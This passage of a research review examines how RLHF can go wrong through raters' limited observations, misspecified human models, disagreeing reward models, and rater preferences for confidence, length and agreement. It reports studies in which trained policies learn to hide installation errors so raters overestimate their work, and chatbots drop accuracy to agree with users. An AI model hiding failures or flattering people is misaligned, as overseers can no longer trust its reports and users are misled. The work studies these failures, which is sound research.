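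In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards, and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the job or hid a failure. If the installation works half the time, and a working installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, then an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. But a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure values it at −0.6, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.7 on average. RLHF will teach the assistant to hide errors unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

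Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a trained policy leads raters to overestimate its work more than the best possible policy does, and looks better as a result. The definition does not require any intention to mislead.

Suspicious raters can instead reward an assistant for unnecessary proof of its work. Suppose the assistant has to install NumPy, a package for numerical work, and a successful installation normally prints nothing. A rater who sees no output may assume the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant can earn a better rating by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a one-hour meeting describing last week's work when 15 minutes would have been enough. The advisor underestimates the student less, but the work suffers because the meeting leaves no time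 to plan the next steps.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these problems must appear whenever RLHF leads away from the best policy. The argument is short. On average,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If a policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse, raters must either overestimate it more than they do the best policy, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

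### What remains unknown when the rater's limits are known

If raters see everything and follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons determine the value of every possible course of behaviour up to an additive constant, because each win rate corresponds to exactly one difference in value. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

If raters see only part of what happened, a developer could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues assume the most favourable case, in which the developer knows exactly what raters would believe after every observation. The developer can then use the raters' comparisons to infer the average value of each observation under those beliefs. Suppose that a successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, that raters consider the two equally likely, and that they value the log at 6. Both kinds of success could be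 worth 6, or success with suppression could be worth 12 and success without it 0. The raters would make the same choices either way, but a system trained on the second set of values would learn to suppress errors.

In general, two sets of values fit the same comparisons if the difference between them, averaged over what the rater believes may have happened, is the same after every observation. Some of these differences are ruled out if the value of a course of behaviour must be the sum of the rewards for the situations it passes through. Lang and colleagues call the remaining differences the ambiguity. In the NumPy example there are none, so a developer who knew the rater's beliefs could work out the true values from the same ratings that cause ordinary RLHF to go wrong.

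In simulations of the CUDA and NumPy tasks, ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, that version still learned to hide errors, because the ratings fit more than one reward. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. The simulated raters' beliefs were known exactly, but real people do not form beliefs about everything a computer might have done, and their beliefs differ. A rater who skims a long answer is like one who sees only a log, except that a developer would have to guess which parts the rater skipped.

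### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

A robot that is wrong about which options a person noticed can misread their choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations of routes across a grid, such errors often didn't change what the robot did, and under some conditions they were provably harmless on average. But in the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

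Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be to infer rewards accurately. They studied demonstrations, in which people perform a task themselves, rather than comparisons. A learner observes what people do and picks the reward that makes those actions most probable under its model of them. Hong and colleagues proved that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value.

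In their illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the person's reward favours either high or low numbers. The learner sees the person choose 0.9 and infers a taste for high numbers. But people with an extreme taste for low numbers are a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to choose a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If that interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the error affects only about one choice in a million, so the model is almost perfect. The one observed choice falls inside the interval, however, and is far more likely to come from someone with an extreme taste for low numbers than from someone with a taste for high ones, so the correct inference is that the person favours low numbers.

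Real people are unlikely to have odd habits at exactly the points that happen to be in the data, and Hong and colleagues say as much. They show that the damage is bounded if the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, as the reward for something steadily increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

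expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the reward, and the error in the model is the average divergence between predicted and actual behaviour in the situations people reach. Halving the model's error then halves the bound. The condition does not always hold, and the researchers describe a simple navigation task that violates it.

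Their experiments were more reassuring than the worst case. They simulated people in grid mazes who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. They also simulated players of a spacecraft-landing game who misjudged its physics or were still learning to play. In each case, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game, most of whom failed to allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the learner's model moved from perfect play toward how these people actually played.

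This is only indirect evidence about reward models for chatbots. The unknown reward in the landing game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to learn the value of correctness, tone, length and many other qualities. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data would identify the right reward if the model of the person were correct, so they did not address the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found.

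### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

If ratings fit more than one reward, reward models trained on the same ratings should score equally well on comparisons similar to those in training but disagree about new answers. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained the same language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the sample of text it reads. From each copy they made five reward models, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes.

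The reward models were similarly accurate on held-out ratings. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, predicted 71.4% of human choices between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the 25 models. For chatbot answers, they predicted 69.2% of choices, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different initial copies each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size.

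Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models had much in common, and some of the different choices may have been equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues also had other reward models score each winning answer. Those scores should be lower than the original model's, since a model tends to choose answers it overrates. But they were lower still when the scoring model came from a different initial copy than when it came from the same one. Part of each model's preference therefore came from its early training on text, before any training on ratings. Disagreement grew during RLHF, especially when the penalty for departing from the starting model was weak, because the policy moved toward answers unlike the ones raters had judged.

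Later work found similar effects in reward models that other developers use. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten leading ones by having them score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the highest scores went to variations of "Love" in the one built on Google's Gemma and "Freedom" in the one built on Meta's Llama. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference to the underlying language models. When they trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared, and it persisted across different sources and amounts of data. Chatbots don't normally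 give one-word answers, but *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test set for reward models, reports that with full answers too, reward models rank their own base model's output slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever data they were trained on.

Differences in raw scores can exaggerate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found an average variance above 4 in their scores for the same answer. Some of that variance may come from constant offsets between the models, which don't affect their predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided such offsets by pulling the scores for each pair of answers toward an average of zero during training.

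For developers, it matters more whether such differences change the resulting chatbot. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when trained against one of the others. More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even found that accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test set was negatively correlated with how much the language models improved.

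*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers the explanation that during RLHF a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, which may look nothing like the answers in a benchmark. Testing on answers from the right language model gave mixed results when Wen and colleagues tried it. The correlation rose slightly for reinforcement learning, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, to 0.64.

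Reward models can also agree on a preference that the ratings do not support. In the chatbot ratings that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, so the ratings were not evidence that people liked lists. After RLHF, about half of the policy's answers contained them. This happened with three of five reward models trained from different initial copies, and also when the policy trained on the average score of all five.

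## Experiments on what raters reward

A reward model can learn to score a wrong answer above a right one if raters tend to prefer polish or confidence. Researchers test whether real raters have these preferences by changing the tone, length or wording of answers whose accuracy they know, then comparing the ratings with the answers' accuracy.

### Confidence and complexity

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how people rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or by people. One group of raters, recruited online, scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, a needless refusal or a departure from the topic. The researchers used separate groups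 because looking for errors can change how people score. The second group also gave overall scores, and in almost every case these followed the listed errors more closely than the first group's scores did.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score when the others stayed the same. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers. Raters may not have minded false statements, or may not have noticed them. The method probably also understates the effect of false statements, because raters also marked the errors, and an answer with an overlooked error counted as correct.

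For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers with five language models, most of them under one of four hidden instructions about tone: to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use short, simple words, or to use long words and technical terms. A third group of raters scored how assertive and how complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions worked. Since an instruction about tone might also change how often a model gets its facts wrong, the researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

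| Hidden instruction | Reported by raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but raters reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers. Raters reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found in assertive answers, compared with more than one for every two in cautious answers.

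These figures are rough. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly, each version had 60, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is six or seven. The raters' figures also combine several judgements of each answer by majority, which hides errors that only one person spotted. If each of four raters had a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority vote that counts ties as half would record it only 22% of the time. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so they differed in more than tone.

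Overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlations do not show which causes which, since an answer may sound more assertive to raters simply because it is good. Assertiveness and complexity also overlapped, since raters scored simply worded answers as less assertive.

Hosking and colleagues found that the number of factual errors raters reported did not differ significantly with the complexity of an answer's language. They had suspected that complex language would make an answer seem intelligent and therefore true. When they checked the answers themselves, they found fewer errors in the complex ones than in the simple ones, so complexity was a slight sign of accuracy in this sample. The evidence that apparent intelligence misleads raters is therefore weaker than the evidence that confidence does.

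### Reading an answer and checking it

Most of these raters were paying attention. Among the 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had planted some that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced answer below its rival more than 97% of the time. An attention check like this can catch raters who don't read the answers, but not those who read them without verifying the facts. A rater can see at a glance that a recipe for sloe gin doesn't answer a question about bicycle repair, but has to search to find out whether the recipe has the right amount of sugar. The error group was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and earned £0.60 per pair, twice the rate for overall scores. They still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found.

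Raters seem to have relied on general impressions instead of checking. They marked the misplaced answers as false and self-contradictory more often than the others, although neither fault depends on the prompt.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of raters passed a simple, visible attention check, even though the researchers had screened the raters, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgement may be subjective.

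Careful readers can also find some errors without looking anything up. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people hard two-choice questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Most participants missed the contradictions or accepted the answer anyway, even though Kim and colleagues had already excluded people who failed an attention check. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may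 partly reflect those particular questions.

### Language errors, length and false facts

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested polish more directly. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors and some had spelling or grammar mistakes, and each kind was written at about 100 words and about 50. For a question about stress, the version with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

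Wu and Aji collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 crowd raters and 200 from 20 people they call experts, who have a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. They report the results as Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so the gaps convert into win rates. The table shows how often the correct 100-word answer would beat each alternative, counting a tie as half a win.

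| Alternative to the correct 100-word answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with spelling errors | 57% | 53% |
| Correct, with grammar errors | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, half as long | 67% | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |

The crowd reacted to length about as strongly as the experts did, and to spelling and grammar slightly more strongly. It differed sharply only on factual errors. More random clicking would have moved all of the crowd's win rates closer to 50%, so the difference looks more like a shared habit of judging what is visible on the page than like random error. The experts' figures are less certain, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

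Crowd raters would prefer a 100-word answer with several major errors to a correct answer half as long 58% of the time, while experts would prefer the short correct answer 69% of the time.

Polished language had a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. The crowd rated a correct answer in bad grammar about level with a grammatical one full of major errors. It preferred the correct answer without grammar mistakes to the one with them only 61% of the time. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of language, both groups had trouble recognising spelling and grammar errors. Separate judgements of accuracy did not help the crowd much either. Among the 50-word answers, it rated the correct version only eight points higher for accuracy than the one with major errors, equivalent to a 51% win rate.

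### Explanations and references

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the supporting detail that most chatbot answers include by showing each participant some of Theta's answers with an explanation and others without one. Participants rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations raised the score of correct answers from 2.58 to 5.52 and the score of wrong answers from 2.81 to 5.51.

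An answer without an explanation deserves a low score for justification, but participants also found a wrong answer with an explanation easier to act on than a correct answer without one, by 5.32 to 2.56. Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Without explanations, participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

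Length alone can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the same mismatch in a smaller study, in which 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

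Raters can also reward references without checking them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which followed a group of evaluators through three rounds of judging answers, reports that they valued dense answers with many references whether or not the references were credible or relevant. This is an observation rather than a measured effect, but it relates more closely to apparent expertise than a test of long words does. There is still little evidence on the effect of technical vocabulary by itself.

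### Expressed uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues also had 179 people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high certainty, each in three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain. When the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it is sensible to react to tone if it carries information.

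In ordinary chatbot answers, hedging is only a weak sign that the answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they contained a hedge and 40.2% of the time when they didn't. Hedging separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater who trusted every answer without a hedge would do somewhat better than one who ignored tone, but would still accept the 75.3% of wrong answers that contained no hedge. RLHF could weaken even this link, since a policy can drop its hedges without getting more facts right.

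A model's stated confidence can also affect people more than it should. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Seeing the answer alone raised their accuracy from 63.0% to 69.0% and their confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%. When the model also stated its confidence, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 62.4% to 69.9%, but participants' confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%.

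The evidence that people prefer the most confident answer is mixed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work that partly attributes confident wording to human preferences for certainty, but also a study in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. People may take a mild hedge as a sign of care but a heavy one as a sign of ignorance. The cautious answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were heavily hedged, and nearly a quarter of them were refusals, so their low quality scores are weak evidence of how raters judge mild hedges.

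### Agreement with the rater

People also tend to prefer answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, first in hypothetical conversations and then in live ones. In both cases, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

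Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no special instructions. On factual questions where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%.

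Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to one of these versions, with which they discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly agreeable one 4.47. For satisfaction, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 and the unmodified one 4.41. But neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users often, so extra flattery may bring little benefit once a chatbot is agreeable.

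The policy questions had no correct answer and the accuracy test used different questions, so the participants were not choosing false answers over true ones. The instructions also changed warmth and tone along with agreement, so participants may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of how it disagreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's advice, and there was no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails.

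In the live conversations, people rated a chatbot's response to their own views, as users do when they vote on their own chats. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest in this situation. Paid raters often judge answers to a stranger's question, so they may show less of this bias.

### Balance and neutrality

There is much less evidence on whether raters reward an answer for sounding balanced. *HumT DumT* (2025), which analyses recorded preferences instead of running an experiment, found that preferred answers scored about 4% lower on a measure of human-like tone. This preference was especially strong in a dataset with many questions about values, which the paper interprets as people preferring a less human-like tone to a chatbot that asserts an opinion. For greetings, however, people preferred the warmer ones.

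This is indirect evidence at best, because how impersonal or chatty an answer is doesn't show whether it is balanced, and the recorded choices also reflected quality, safety and clarity. A direct test would need questions where giving both sides is accurate, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and questions where it is misleading, such as whether the Moon landings happened. If raters liked the two-sided answer equally well in both cases, they would be rewarding the appearance of balance.

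### More time, expertise or sources

Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before they could submit each comparison. At about 240 words a minute, two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read, so 20 seconds was not long enough to read both and check their facts. Every worker had the same delay, so the experiment does not show whether it helped.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with or without AI explanations or retrieved passages. The time they spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099). This is only weak evidence that extra time doesn't help, because people chose how long to spend and probably spent longer on claims they found hard. According to Kim and colleagues, the study was also small, with 16 participants in each condition.

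Expertise seems to matter more. Wu and Aji's experts were much better than crowd workers at rejecting major factual errors. However, they qualified as experts by having a degree, and a master's degree in history, for example, would not help a rater check a dose of medicine. The questions also needed no specialist knowledge, and the experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, so their advantage may have come from care or time as much as from knowledge.

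The clearest evidence concerns sources, which helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. When Kim and colleagues added three links to Theta's answers without explanations, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, and acceptance of correct ones rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. When the answers also had explanations, links reduced acceptance of wrong ones from 82.8% to 76.9%. With both explanations and links, people rated correct answers as better justified than wrong ones (5.99 versus 5.44), but with explanations alone they rated the two equally.

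Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. People spent about twice as long on a question when they clicked. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly only 37.0% of the time even after clicking, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. The links may not explain the whole difference, since people who click may be more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, while a chatbot's references can be irrelevant or invented.

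*CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, found a smaller gain from web access. On older claims, people helped by a language model were right 79.3% to 85.0% of the time, depending on their education. Adding web retrieval raised each group's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

### Whether a reward model would learn these preferences

None of these results shows that a reward model would learn the same preference. Many of the experiments measured trust or acceptance, or had separate groups score different chatbots. A 9% higher average rating does not show how often the same person would prefer the sycophantic answer after seeing both. A preference for confidence can affect training only if the answers that raters compare differ in confidence.

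Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of the preference in finished chatbots. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in size, training data and design. Command 52B, from Blunsom and Bartolo's employer Cohere, had also learned from preference scores, though not through the same kind of reinforcement learning, and it sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same quality. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training otherwise identical models on ratings that differ only in how much the raters favor confidence.

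## How consistent recorded ratings are

Public datasets record how raters judged ordinary chatbot answers, but usually not which answers were accurate. Researchers can still check whether a rater judges the same answers the same way twice and whether different raters agree. Both checks can reveal random error, but neither would detect a consistent preference for the more polished answer if all the raters shared it.

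### Scoring the same thing twice

Few preference datasets include repeat judgments of the same item by the same rater. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets that allow some repeat tests. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. For the other, described in *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

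Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. The researchers kept pairs that the same rater had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

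### Four reasons why a score might change

Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four categories based on research into surveys and decision-making. They argue that developers should not treat all such differences as the same kind of noise.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
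|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | "Hello", answered with a polite greeting | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference built on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement fault | 4 | The chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | The chatbot agrees with the user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

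The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from work on political surveys in the 1960s. When researchers asked the same people the same question months apart, the two answers were often barely related. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the greeting as a case of this because they could think of no preference that would explain a 90-point range.

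The answer about the celebrity is different, because a reader could reasonably see it as balanced or as evasive. The rater may have rewarded it for balance on one occasion and penalised it for evasion on the other. For the repeated question, the score of 1 fits an obvious failure, while the 47 suggests that the rater did not read the answer. The scores for the insurrection answer were moderate and only 22 points apart, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a real view that had not yet settled.

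The paper proposes handling each category differently: excluding or downweighting ratings that reflect no opinion, asking better questions when people form preferences on the spot, and fixing the rating task or screening raters when measurement fails. Only real preferences would go into training at full weight.

The sorting depended heavily on judgement. For each case, Ghafouri and colleagues considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference. They put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, in the "no real opinion" category, but none of the 18 cases about subjective matters, contested values or creative tasks. They see this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they had used the type of content to assign the categories, so a close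 match between the two was likely. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe what a rater was thinking.

Scores may also depend on the rest of the conversation. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but an appendix describes PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. In one of the "no real opinion" cases, a user gave thanks for some investment advice and the model replied politely. The rater scored this exchange 100 once and 50 another time. If the two exchanges ended different conversations, the rater may have been scoring the advice.

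### How many pairs were real repeats

The appendices also show that of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, which is reasonable if one was better. The 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model are a fairer test of consistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many such repeats received similar scores, so these pairs do not give a rate of inconsistency.

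A second appendix table is hard to reconcile with the headline figure for PRISM, which is that 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. At the same similarity threshold of 0.9, the second table lists 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference. It also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, a figure that seems to come from this larger set.

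In the larger set, the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which Ghafouri and colleagues present as a sign that the result is robust. But scores for the same answer should get closer as the prompts become more alike, so the steady rate may instead mean that most of these pairs also compare different answers.

The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. The two prompts in each pair had similar embeddings, but one of the researchers read them and found that only three pairs were the same request in different words. In each of the other four, one request was more harmful. For example, one prompt was a question about how a school records and shares pupils' grades, and the other was about what personal details it records. Raters gave the first an average harm score of 28.4 and the second 51.1.

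On these four pairs, the appendix counts raters as consistent if they scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. The headline figure of 35.7% counts the same raters as inconsistent. This applies to 106 of the 240 cases (44%). The main text defines consistency on these pairs differently, but the published counts add up only under the appendix's definition.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence that wording affects scores. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 judgements, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for these two requests were also 15 points apart, so many raters may have seen a real difference or found the same wording more alarming. For two questions about how to reverse-engineer an app, 22.2% of raters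 gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3) because individual raters' shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

For the third pair, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. Both questions averaged 6.2, and scores that close to the end of the scale have little room to vary. The same problem affects raters who score most things near 100, since someone whose scores all fall between 90 and 100 can't give two scores 15 points apart.

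Ghafouri and colleagues partly address this by replacing the fixed 15 points with one standard deviation of each rater's own differences. In a larger set of less similar prompts, this lowered the rate from 54.0% to 46.4% in PRISM and from 37.3% to 31.0% in PluriHarms. But almost any rater would show inconsistency under the adjusted test, because a rater whose scores differ by only a few points has a small standard deviation, and some of the differences will exceed it.

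### Consistency and harm verdicts

To study the consequences for safety ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of the rater's scores

A value near 1 means that the scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the combined judgement more permissive rather than just adding neutral noise. They report that dropping the least consistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether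 a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Dividing by a rater's own variance corrects for how much of the scale they use overall, but a rater who sees real differences between the prompts in a theme can still look as inconsistent as an unstable one. Suppose five privacy requests range from mild to serious. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five 100. If both raters' scores vary as widely in random groups as the first rater's five scores do, the first has an inconsistency of 1 and the second has 0, even though the first may have read more carefully. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so scores should often vary within a theme. Strict raters who score everything in a serious theme near 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the correlation.

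In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe repeatedly sampling five raters for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with sampling from all raters, sampling from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and sampling from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine them, although Ghafouri and colleagues do not say so.

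Verdicts would probably change less often with ordinary safety data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests. They drew 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can easily move a verdict across the cut-off. There are also no correct answers against which to check whether the stricter verdicts were better.

### Inattention or lack of opinion

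Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for the repeat results, that raters were not paying attention. Inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently. It also depended on the wording and type of content, which the researchers would not expect if raters were just disengaged. They found no separate group of bad raters. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted it.

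The paper offers little support for the claim about attention checks, since neither its main experiments nor its appendices compare raters who passed with raters who failed. Inattention could also explain the link with content, because people may take less care over a greeting than over a political question. The smooth distribution is evidence against a few careless raters being the cause, but all raters may lapse occasionally. A rater who moves the slider without thinking could give the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

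Whether random scores come from carelessness or from having no opinion matters more for collecting ratings than for training on them, because both blur a reward model's scores in the same way. Screening out careless raters will not help if careful ones have no view, but letting them answer "unsure" might.

The repeat tests also used scores, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater who scores the neutral answer 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to the same rude answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than judging an abstract question, and that raters probably have stable preferences about many clear differences in quality. They say it is still unknown whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

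### How often raters disagree, and why

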